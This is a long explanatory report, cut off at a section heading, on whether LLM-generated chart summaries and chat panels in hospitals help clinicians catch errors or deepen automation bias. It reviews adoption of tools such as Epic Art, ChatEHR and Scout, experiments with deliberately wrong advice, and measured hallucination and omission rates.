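# AI chart summaries with question panels: do follow-up questions help clinicians catch errors or deepen automation bias?

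## AI chart summaries, question panels and automation bias

An electronic health record (EHR), or chart, is the digital file of a patient's notes, results, orders and letters. Many hospitals now offer clinicians AI chart summaries, in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, condenses part or all of that file. Some also offer a question panel, an optional chat or search box where clinicians can ask an LLM about one patient's record. Clinicians still make the decisions, so they must judge how far to trust what the LLM has written.

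Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Researchers were studying it in medical software long before hospitals had LLMs. A question panel could reduce this bias by giving clinicians an easy way to test a doubtful line in the summary, but it could also deepen the bias because the answer comes from the same kind of system that wrote the line.

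### Why clinicians want a summary

Charts are long and repetitive. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, an analysis of more than 100 million notes, reports that over half of all text, more than 16.5 billion words, was duplicated. Clinicians copied from their own earlier notes about as much as from other people's. Copying is a reasonable way to cope with a badly designed system, but it can keep outdated information in the chart, which matters for any summary. For example, a medicine that a specialist stopped in May can still appear in lists copied into a dozen later notes.

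Joel Gordon, a family physician and chief medical information officer at UW Health in Wisconsin, compares the average chart to *Moby Dick* in length. He adds that emergency and urgent care physicians, who usually don't know the patient, have only minutes to get through it (Gross, 2026, *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations*).

Physicians with scheduled appointments do not have much longer to read the record. In a survey of 302 physicians, *Physicians' Use of Electronic Health Record Data Elements and Decision Support Tools*, 58% of the cardiologists and 64% of the general medicine physicians said they spent three to ten minutes in the record before a visit. A thorough reading takes longer. The 29 physicians in *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* spent an average of 24 minutes and 20 seconds reviewing complex cases, with a range from about nine minutes to nearly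 an hour. *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* found that an entire in-person primary care visit at the US Veterans Health Administration lasted about as long, 23.9 minutes, and that clinicians already spent 35% of it on record work. Across specialties, American outpatient physicians spent 1.1 hours on chart review for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, according to *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*.

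These figures come from different groups of doctors and are only roughly comparable, but they show that few clinicians read the whole chart before AI summaries were introduced. The fair comparison for a summary is therefore a hurried skim, which also leads to errors.

### What the software does

To produce a summary, the software collects material from the record, gives it to an LLM with an instruction, and displays the text the LLM writes. Products differ mostly in how they collect the material. With ChatEHR, which Stanford Medicine built for its own hospitals, the clinician first picks data sources and a time range. The software then puts that part of the record in the model's context window, which is the text the model can take in at one time. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that if the record is too long, the system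 splits it into chunks and processes them in parallel. Scout, from Duke University's health system, instead searches the notes, laboratory results, medications, pathology and imaging reports in several steps and writes from what it retrieves.

Both designs filter the chart considerably before the clinician reads anything. They exclude material outside the time range, anything the search missed, and anything the model left out.

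An unsupported claim in an AI summary is a statement that is missing from the record or contradicted by it. Shah and colleagues call the first kind a hallucination, such as mentioning a procedure that nobody documented, and the second an inaccuracy, such as giving a laboratory value as 5.0 when the record has 3.5. A summary can also omit the one fact that mattered without saying anything false, and a count of unsupported claims will not include that omission.

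In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman comes to the emergency department after hitting her head in a fall. The AI chart summary lists apixaban, a blood thinner, among her current medicines, which matters a good deal for how doctors treat a head injury. The doctor types into the question panel, "Is she on a blood thinner?" The panel answers, "Yes, apixaban 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation," with a source link to a clinic note from June. Somebody had copied an old medication list into that note. In a letter from May, a cardiologist had stopped the apixaban after a stomach bleed, but neither the summary nor the answer drew on that letter. The panel might well have found it if the doctor had asked, "Has anyone stopped or changed her apixaban this year?"

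### The main systems in 2026

Epic, which holds 43.7% of the acute-care hospital EHR market, has the widest reach. Its AI assistant for clinicians, Art, includes a feature called Insights that summarises the chart before a visit. Epic reported in February 2026 that clinicians used Insights more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times the November 2025 figure. By August, over 300 healthcare organisations were using Art's summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

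Going by Epic's announcements and press coverage, its chart summaries are in routine use, but its question panel is still at the stage of pilots and early users. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that in 2026 Art would support conversational search across a patient's notes, orders, medications, imaging and billing data. *Epic says AI charting for clinicians gets strong feedback* (Southwick, 2026) reported that a pilot began in March at Tampa General Hospital in which a physician can ask the chart a question aloud. Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS26* (2026) gives the example of asking how a patient's blood pressure is trending, and adds that Art will also answer unasked questions that it infers from the conversation in the room. In August Fierce Healthcare still described voice interaction with Art as something Epic was adding. That same month four clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana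 started using a redesigned visit screen. One of them asked Art for a summary of a last-minute patient and, by Epic's account, had the relevant points within seconds, each with a link to the source note.

Some academic hospitals moved faster with their own panels. Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers (a group that includes nurse practitioners and physician assistants) in September 2025, and Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page lists more than 3,400 active users by July 2026. Duke made Scout available to 8,306 accounts that month, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Scout is a borderline case of a chat tool. The version in that study attached a citation to each claim but kept no memory between requests, so a clinician who wanted to follow up had to start again.

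Chart Hero, Penn Medicine's sidebar in the record, has far fewer users than the other two tools. Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero* page lists over 50 test users as of January 2026, while Otto (2026), in *New AI tool helps doctors to sift and synthesize patient data*, gave the number as 30 in the same month. Chart Hero also has a wider role, since it will suggest possible courses of action if a doctor asks. Duke's team says Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, and Nigam Shah, who led the work on ChatEHR, says in Stanford's *AI lets clinicians ‘chat’ with medical records* that ChatEHR is not meant for medical advice.

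Outside companies sell panels too. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambience Healthcare unveils Epic-integrated AI copilot*, the start-up's Chart Chat runs inside Epic and combines the patient's data with BMJ Best Practice, a medical reference work. In September 2026 OpenAI let healthcare organisations connect Epic records to ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), the first sample question is what has changed since the patient's last visit.

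Epic's Insights is a summary that Art prepares for the clinician before the visit. In ChatEHR, Scout and Chart Hero, the clinician usually requests a summary in the same box used for all other questions, so the same system produces both the summary and any later answers.

### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

Researchers distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output. In the invented case, the doctor would make one by giving the woman a drug to reverse apixaban, which she no longer takes. An omission error is missing something because the automated system did not mention it. The summary left out her stomach bleed, so a doctor who relied on it might send her home with ibuprofen, which can cause another bleed.

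The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A clinician who rejected every AI statement would never make a commission error, but would also lose correct information, including facts that a ten-minute skim would have missed. Epic says that 68% of the users it surveyed had learned something new about a patient, which they would not otherwise have found, from visit summaries that draw on other organisations' notes. This vendor survey rests on users' impressions, but the benefit is plausible given how little of a chart anyone has time to read. Measuring appropriate reliance requires both the share of correct statements that clinicians accept and the share of wrong ones that they reject, because a tool can improve one and worsen the other.

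### Two hypotheses about the panel

The optimistic view, called the checking hypothesis here, is that a question panel helps doctors catch more errors by making checking easier. A doctor who half-doubts a line in the summary may not spend five minutes searching old letters, but will spend ten seconds typing a question, so more doubts lead to checks. Jonathan Chen, a hospital physician at Stanford, made a similar point during ChatEHR's pilot when he said that a physician can follow a summary with probing questions about the patient's history.

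Some anecdotes suggest that question panels help clinicians find information. Shah and colleagues quote a pilot user on a lymph node biopsy that the laboratory could not diagnose after almost 70 stains. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from an outside institution, and a specialist team then reviewed the case again and reached a definite answer. The panel clearly made a buried fact easy to find, but nobody in the story was checking a machine's statement, which is the situation the checking hypothesis concerns.

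The substitution hypothesis is that doctors consult the panel instead of the record. A doctor who half-doubts the summary asks the panel, gets a fluent answer that matches the summary, and stops there, feeling she has checked. But both outputs come from similar software reading the same copied medication list, so she has become more confident without any new evidence. Shah and colleagues themselves warn, in a single sentence, that saving time with AI risks automation bias. Tessa Cook, a radiologist who uses Chart Hero, told Otto about a day when it was down: "I have to figure all of this out by myself? Are you kidding?" This is one person's joke, but it describes someone who now goes to the panel first.

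Clinicians who use the panels save time largely by not reading the chart. This is both the panels' selling point and the worry about them, which makes the dispute hard to settle from a distance.

Whether a question panel helps doctors catch errors depends on how often they ask about the wrong statement, how often the panel repeats the error, and how often they still open the record. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 charts each have one wrong statement in the summary. Without a panel, doctors open the record on that point in 30 charts and catch the error every time. With a panel, they ask about the statement in 60 charts. If the panel answers correctly in half of those and the doctors believe it over the summary, they catch 30 errors. If they also open the record in 30% of the remaining 70 charts, they catch another 21, for a total of 51. If they have stopped opening the record, the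 total is 30, the same as without the panel, but in another 30 charts a doctor has now seen the error confirmed. If they have stopped opening the record and the panel repeats the error two times out of three, the total drops to 20.

The cleanest way to tell the hypotheses apart is to seed summaries with deliberate errors and see whether clinicians catch them. One group would get the summary and the record, and another would also get the question panel. The results would support the checking hypothesis if the panel group caught more of the seeded errors without rejecting more correct statements, and if their confidence fell on wrong statements and rose on correct ones. They would support substitution if the panel group caught the same number of errors or fewer, while opening fewer source notes and growing more confident in both correct and wrong statements.

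Heavy use, high satisfaction and shorter chart review are among the easiest things for hospitals to measure, but we would expect to see them whether question panels help clinicians catch errors or deepen automation bias. In a randomised trial at Duke, summarised by Yeh and colleagues, clinicians finished their tasks 37.6% faster with Scout, and their work was no less accurate by the trial's preset margin. That is a real benefit, but average accuracy over mostly correct outputs is weak evidence of what clinicians did when the output was wrong.

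The answer may also differ between wrong statements and omissions. A doctor can see a wrong statement on the screen, doubt it and ask about it. To catch an omission, she would have to think of the stomach bleed unprompted, or ask something broad, such as whether there is any reason to avoid ibuprofen, and then depend on the panel to find what the summary left out.

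## What studies of clinical decision support found about automation bias

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians advice or warnings while they decide, such as an alert that two drugs interact. Much of what is known about automation bias in medicine comes from experiments in which researchers built versions that deliberately gave wrong advice and recorded what clinicians did with it. The software they tested differs from a question panel, so some of the findings probably apply to panels better than others.

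### From cockpits to clinics

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation research, as does the distinction between omission and commission errors. A pilot making an omission error might overlook an engine fault because no warning light came on, while a pilot making a commission error might shut down a healthy engine because a warning light did come on. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the definition of automation bias by Mosier and colleagues, which later medical studies also use.

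*Check the box!*, another paper on hiring software, reports that people in flight simulator experiments showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Crews were as prone to the bias as people deciding alone.

*Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease consultations, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who did some of this research, on two separate effects. Automated cues seemed to make people less likely to look for other information and less likely to think hard about the information they had. Making it easier to check would address only the first effect.

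The best-known explanation, which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey set out in 2010, is about attention. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) summarises it. When a machine handles part of a job well, people move their attention elsewhere, and their grasp of that part weakens. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they learn not to watch and are not paying attention when the machine does fail. On this account, over-reliance is partly "learned carelessness". Janhonen and colleagues conclude that experts are no better protected from it than amateurs, though the experiments on doctors only partly support that.

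The account also fits earlier studies that Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) cite in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. In those studies, some people followed wrong advice even though they had looked at everything they needed to reject it, which researchers call "looking but not seeing".

### When decision support misleads

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies from healthcare and other fields. Most research showed that decision support improved performance overall. However, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms. If doctors working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, they would get about 25 wrong after receiving wrong advice. Heavy workload and time pressure made the bias worse.

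A doctor who follows wrong advice may not have known the right answer. A later experiment by Goddard's team, described in Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019), distinguished not knowing from deferring to the advice by having clinicians prescribe for 20 hypothetical patients before they saw any advice. They then saw simulated advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their prescriptions. The advice improved accuracy in 13.1% of cases, but Lyell and colleagues report that the experiment also found a statistically significant shift from right answers to wrong ones.

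Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, screened 890 papers and reviewed 40, only six of them from healthcare, to see which tasks produce automation bias. They rated each task for verification complexity, meaning how hard it is to check whether the automation is right. They found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the output was hard to check. The prevailing view in human factors research had been that the bias occurs only when people are multitasking, as a pilot does when monitoring several instruments. Few of the 40 studies reported a statistical test against people working without automation, so the evidence for this pattern is patchy and gives no reliable estimate of the effect's size.

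The pattern still gives some support to the checking hypothesis. If people defer most when checking is hard, a question panel should reduce automation bias, provided it really lets clinicians check the summary.

### The electronic prescribing experiment

The prescribing study by Lyell and colleagues is the most informative of these experiments, because it tested the same people with right advice, wrong advice and no advice. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each scenario listed three or eight medicines, one of them dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of these nine possible errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

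In three scenarios the software raised an alert about the dangerous medicine. In another three it missed the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. In the remaining three it gave no alerts, and the students knew it was not checking.

The students had every chance to get it right. The researchers told them that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect" and that they should always double-check. Each alert gave direct access to a standard drug reference, which the students could also open from the prescribing screen. They still went wrong in a large share of scenarios:

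| Alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine | Left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions. Based on these figures, if the alerts were right in 95% of scenarios, students would miss the dangerous medicine about 12% of the time, compared with 49% without alerts. That assumes they would check as much as they did in this study, which is probably optimistic. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which more accurate automation increased automation bias, making people worse at catching the remaining failures.

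Neither interruptions nor complexity changed the size of the bias. The complex scenarios contained 17 pieces of relevant information, compared with six in the simple ones. Students found the complex scenarios more demanding, but without alerts they missed nearly half of the errors in both. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a further analysis of the same experiment, found that students who made omission errors had experienced lower cognitive load than those who did not. This is even harder to reconcile with the idea that overload causes the bias. These students may just have stopped making an effort, as the attention account would predict.

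The 2019 paper also analysed the system's log of when students opened the drug reference. Students spent 34% of their time reading it without alerts, 18.2% with correct alerts and 26.6% with wrong ones. Fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when the software missed it than when there were no alerts.

Students who skipped the relevant page made more errors, but many who opened it still made them. With wrong alerts, 46% missed the dangerous medicine despite having opened the page that would have shown the danger. Inexperience explains some of this, since 35% did the same with no alerts. Results were similar for false alarms. Of the students who looked up the safe medicine, 45.9% left it out, although the page contradicted the alert. Time spent reading made some difference. With wrong alerts, students who wrongly left out the safe medicine had spent 23.6% of their time in the reference,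 compared with 29.7% for those who included it.

The evidence that alerts reduce checking is stronger than the evidence that reduced checking causes errors. The researchers controlled the alerts, so the alerts caused the drop in checking. But the students chose how much to read, and careful students may both read more and make fewer errors. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* describes a causal link as very likely. The link probably exists, but its size is uncertain. Both findings also come from students with little prescribing experience, working on patients who could not come to harm.

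### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Specialists are also vulnerable to automation bias. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists also saw a category suggested by what they believed was a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product.

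The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

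Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these figures do not show how the radiologists would have done alone. Part of the gap between right and wrong advice comes from the help that the right suggestions gave. The prescribing experiment is better in this respect because it had a condition without alerts.

Sánchez adds that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for any patient. It is hard to know which way these differences bias the result. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion every three or four cases have more reason to become suspicious than they would with a tool that is wrong once in a hundred, but they might look harder when reading for real patients.

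A missing prompt can also mislead clinicians. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and had an unusually high number of AI errors, but the comparison with unaided reading shows that readers using the AI overlooked cancers they would often have found by themselves.

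Evidence from outside the laboratory is rarer. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (heart tracings) that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Some of this deference is not specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment that attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and the advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A doctor who relies on a colleague to look something up in the chart is also exposed to their mistakes.

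People are also poor judges of whether they have been misled. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 randomised crossover study in which AI made clinicians faster and more accurate, but nearly half of the errors they made while using it involved automation bias. In interviews, all the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. If hospitals ask users whether they catch the AI's mistakes, users will probably say they do, even when they don't.

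### Wrong advice from LLMs

LLMs give advice in fluent prose, which may sound more certain than it should. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of how physicians handle such advice when it is wrong. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult an LLM's suggestions. One group's suggestions were unmodified, while the other group's contained deliberately inserted, clinically significant errors in three cases. According to Sánchez, the physicians whose suggestions contained the inserted errors reasoned less accurately.

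Since every physician in the trial had taken the course, the results show that it did not make them immune to automation bias, but not whether they would have done worse without it. The trial is still closer to the situation of a question panel than the alert and mammogram studies are, because the advice was text from an LLM and the physicians decided for themselves whether to consult it. Being free to ignore the LLM did not protect them from its errors. However, the cases tested diagnostic reasoning, not whether a physician could establish what was in a long record.

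*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger simulated study, with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably this means the odds), while incorrect support reduced accuracy to significantly below the level without AI. As with the prescribing alerts, the clinicians gained from good advice and lost from bad advice because they followed both.

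### Experience, and other evidence on the other side

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) found one group that wrong LLM-generated advice hardly affected. In the study, 20 radiology residents read written reports of 15 invented breast imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer and a short interpretation. Each case had two versions, one with an estimate that agreed with the experts and one with an estimate that was wrong by a wide margin, and each resident saw only one of them.

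Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in years four and five, who had all finished a breast imaging rotation, were almost as accurate when the estimate was wrong (89.3%) as when it was right (90.7%). They also had less confidence in the wrong estimates, giving them a median rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the junior residents.

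The study is small, with ten residents in each group, but the difference is large. Surprisingly, the trainees resisted wrong advice that misled far more experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment. The difference in material probably explains much of this. A written report describes what is in the image, so anyone who knows the rules can see that a 5% risk does not fit. Someone reading an actual mammogram must first decide what is there, and a suggestion can influence that step as well.

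Other research mostly agrees that clinical experience helps. The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?* reports a study in which physicians with less practice at reading X-rays trusted AI advice more than radiologists did. But PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* calls the evidence conflicting, because clinicians rely less on technology as they gain confidence in their own decisions, but can come to doubt their instincts and accept the technology's mistakes as they grow familiar with it. Both effects could apply to a senior doctor who has used a question panel every day for a year.

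The largest trial with a reassuring result included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, then writes a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Their consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes in the control group.

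Tao and colleagues were worried about automation bias, so they looked for traces of the chatbot in a sample of 876 specialists' notes. Using these notes, they trained a classifier to tell whether the patient had used the chatbot. It did little better than guessing (F1 = 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, p = 0.81). They also found no significant differences when they compared history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists were not simply adopting the chatbot's content.

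The comparison of the chatbot's reports with the specialists' notes is good evidence against wholesale copying in clinics with real patients. However, copying was difficult because the specialists read the report on the patient's phone and could not paste it into the record. The researchers also seeded no errors, so the comparison cannot show how specialists responded to wrong advice. If a report suggests the diagnosis a specialist would have reached anyway, her note will look the same whether she thought it through or took the chatbot's word. The reports substantially agreed with the notes on diagnosis in 66.7% of cases, and in most of the others the specialist had written nothing to compare. Of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot helpful for decisions, 63 picked its preliminary diagnoses as a valued feature.

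Doctors can also err by ignoring good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4, an older LLM from OpenAI. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians did not always defer to GPT-4, and they might have scored higher if they had. The students in the prescribing experiment also overrode correct alerts and prescribed the dangerous medicine in 8.3% of scenarios.

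### What should carry over to question panels

Most of the decision support systems studied told clinicians what to conclude or do, for example that a mammogram belonged in a certain category or that a drug was unsafe. A question panel mainly reports what the record says and leaves the decision to the doctor. Goddard and colleagues list giving information instead of a recommendation as one way that can reduce automation bias. If that holds for panels, they should be safer than the experiments suggest.

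A radiologist given a wrong suggestion can still check it against the mammogram on the screen, and the students could check the advice against the patient's history. A doctor who asks a panel whether a patient takes a blood thinner, however, often has nothing to check the answer against unless she opens the record. Although the panel leaves the treatment decision to her, she can reason well from a wrong answer she has no reason to doubt and still give the wrong treatment.

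Displayed information can mislead people even when they have the correct version to hand. PSQH describes a nurse fetching Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, from an automated dispensing cabinet. The cabinet's screen showed diltiazem, which lowers blood pressure and slows the heart. The nurse noticed that the screen and the medication record disagreed, but trusted the screen. By morning the patient had very low blood pressure and a slow pulse. This is a single case, but the screen misled the nurse by displaying only a drug name, without recommending anything.

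The findings on the effort of checking should carry over to question panels, where some answers are harder to check than others. In the invented case of the woman with the head injury, her cardiologist had stopped her apixaban in May. If the panel answers that she takes it, a doctor can easily confirm that a clinic note from June lists it. To find out whether that list is out of date, the doctor has to search for other documents without knowing which ones to look for. If the panel answers that there is no record of a bleed, the doctor can confirm it only by going through the whole chart. The work on verification complexity suggests that doctors would be most inclined to accept this kind of answer unchecked. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* similarly notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine's advice is that a case is normal.

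Facts in a chart can be easier to check than findings in an image. A second look at a mammogram may leave a radiologist just as unsure, but a cardiologist's letter can settle a question about a patient's history once someone finds it. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped most in tasks like colonoscopy partly because doctors can easily check a flagged spot. If that hypothesis is right, a question panel could help a lot when it leads the doctor to the right document.

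The evidence on workload is mixed. Clinicians turn to summaries and panels when they are short of time, which is when Goddard and colleagues would expect more automation bias. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* also warns that people are least likely to catch errors at the end of a shift, when they are handling several tasks and using a system that has generally been reliable. However, the prescribing experiment found no effect of interruptions or complexity, and the students who missed errors had lower cognitive load. A doctor with plenty of time may also fail to check if she has come to trust the panel.

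The protection from clinical experience may carry over least to chart summaries. The senior residents could reject a wrong cancer risk because they knew what the risk should be, but knowing medicine does not tell a doctor whether a particular patient stopped a drug in May. An experienced doctor will spot an impossible dose, or a drug that makes no sense for the patient's condition, but apixaban looks ordinary in a 74-year-old with atrial fibrillation. Knowing the patient would help. A family doctor who has seen the woman for ten years might remember the stomach bleed, while an emergency physician with thirty years' experience would have no way of knowing about it. If this is right, panels are riskiest in the emergency department and on night shifts, where they also save the most time.

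Unlike an alert, a panel requires the doctor to ask. She may already have a doubt, and her attention is on the point in question, which should help her if the attention account is right. How much it helps is unclear, since the physicians in the Qazi trial could also choose when to consult the LLM. Having an answer may also change what she does next. In the X-ray study reported by The Medical Republic, the researchers thought that an AI diagnosis led physicians to test whether it was correct instead of searching for their own evidence. David Lyell, who led the prescribing experiment, told the outlet that this change in approach was itself a form of automation bias. A doctor who gets an answer about apixaban may search the chart for apixaban, find the June note and never see the letter from May.

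A record of past accuracy should matter at least as much for panels as for alerts. Ten correct suggestions were enough to set up the Dratsch experiment, and a doctor who uses a panel every day could see that many correct answers in one shift. She will also miss some wrong ones. A student who looked up a false alarm could see that the drug reference contradicted it, but a wrong answer about a chart is discovered only if someone opens the right document or the patient comes to harm. If the woman with the head injury recovers well, her doctor may never learn that the apixaban answer was wrong, and will trust the panel a little more next time.

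## Errors in AI summaries and how often reviewing clinicians miss them

Hospitals have started counting errors in the AI summaries their clinicians read. Fewer studies have measured how many of these errors clinicians notice, and the results depend heavily on the kind of error.

### Four kinds of error

The clearest examples of hallucination come from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, including drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking habits that nobody had discussed. A made-up penicillin allergy could lead doctors to avoid the best antibiotic for years. Once a clinician signs the note, the allergy becomes part of the record, so a later AI chart summary that repeats it would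 count as accurate.

Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, an inaccuracy is a statement that contradicts the record. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), Kahl, Frieden and colleagues collected comments from ten physicians at UC San Diego Health on summaries that Epic's software generated from recent patients' notes. One patient's cardiology note described aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, as severe, but the summary described it as moderate. Doctors often replace a severely narrowed valve but usually just monitor a moderately narrowed one, so the error could delay an operation. Kahl and colleagues count this as a hallucination, while Shah and colleagues' definitions would make it an inaccuracy. Such differences in definitions are one reason error rates from different papers are hard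 to compare.

The physicians in San Diego also found that one summary left out a patient's tests for a kidney transplant, even though one of the notes the tool had summarised mentioned them.

Slanted emphasis is harder to identify, because a summary can mislead even if every sentence is true and no important fact is missing. For example, a summary for a man with chest pain might open with four sentences about his anxiety and end with a clause about his father's heart attack at 48. A doctor who reads it will probably consider a panic attack before a heart problem. If the order were reversed, the same facts would point her toward a heart problem first. Software that checks statements against the record one at a time would find no error in either version.

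Clinicians in the scribe trial noticed something similar. In the survey, 16% saw bias in the output, and one doctor said that after a consultation about several things the tool had "emphasised the more minor problems". The doctor could tell because they had been at the consultation, but someone reading a chart summary for a patient they have never met has no memory of events to compare it with.

An omission can also be a form of slant. One of the San Diego summaries left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe mood condition linked to the menstrual cycle, although her medicines had changed because of it. The physician wondered whether the LLM was biased against considering women's symptoms. A single case cannot settle that. If a model did tend to drop such symptoms, each omission would look ordinary, and reviewers would have to compare many summaries to see the pattern.

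EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* reports a warning, from a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, that AI summaries carry risks the US Food and Drug Administration's existing safeguards do not clearly cover. Slant in a summary would be hard to regulate in any case, because there is no single correct order for a patient's history, and a cardiologist and a psychiatrist would reasonably want different information first.

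### How many errors current summaries contain

Shah and colleagues estimated an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary (0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies) across 719 summaries that ChatEHR wrote for Stanford's clinicians between September and December 2025. Half of the summaries had one unsupported claim or none, so the rest must have averaged about four. Readers can't tell from the text which group a summary belongs to.

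The team had also reviewed errors by hand during the July 2025 pilot and found that most fell into a few types. The LLM got the order of events wrong, mixed up laboratory values or vital signs, credited an action to the wrong person, or misread the overall plan, such as by confusing tests for a lung problem with tests for a heart problem. All of these errors can seem plausible, since a wrong potassium level, for example, looks like a correct one unless the number is absurd.

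To get the average, the team used a second LLM to compare each piece of a summary with the most similar passages in the record. This method cannot count omissions, because it checks only what the summary contains. It would also tend to accept a statement based on an outdated note, such as the apixaban entry in the invented case of the 74-year-old woman with a head injury.

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York have evaluated the inpatient version of Epic's Insights. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they used software to split 671 summaries into 40,452 short statements, and it flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about seven of the 60 statements in an average summary. In a small check of 295 statements, the software agreed with physicians 96.95% of the time. At that rate, they would disagree on about two statements per summary,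 so seven is only a rough figure.

Yesil Science describes the flagged statements as fabricated, but the figures don't establish that. Depending on how strict the software was, it could have flagged anything from an invented operation to a slightly wrong date. Without a breakdown by severity, it is hard to know how many of the seven could have harmed a patient.

The figures also don't show that ChatEHR is three times as accurate as Insights. The two teams used different detectors and may have drawn the line between supported and unsupported statements differently, and a longer summary has more room for errors. In both sets of figures, though, a typical summary contains at least one statement worth doubting.

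The Epic summaries drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes the inpatient tool as analysing recent patient data, so it is supposed to skip most of a long chart. Because much of a chart is duplicated, those notes could contain far more than 5.8% of the information. But a cardiologist's letter from several months earlier could easily be among the notes the summary didn't use.

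The researchers also compared 385 pairs of summaries in which the tool had regenerated the text, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. The differences are not necessarily errors, because two accurate summaries can select different facts. But they mean that what a summary leaves out depends partly on chance, and that two doctors who open the same chart may start with different accounts of the patient.

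In a survey of clinicians, 97.8% found the tool easy to use and 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little verification. Yesil Science interprets the second figure as a sign of scepticism, since more than half of the clinicians were not comfortable doing so. But 45.9% is high for a tool with about seven flagged statements in each summary. The survey also could not measure how much checking clinicians actually did.

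### Older models and human authors

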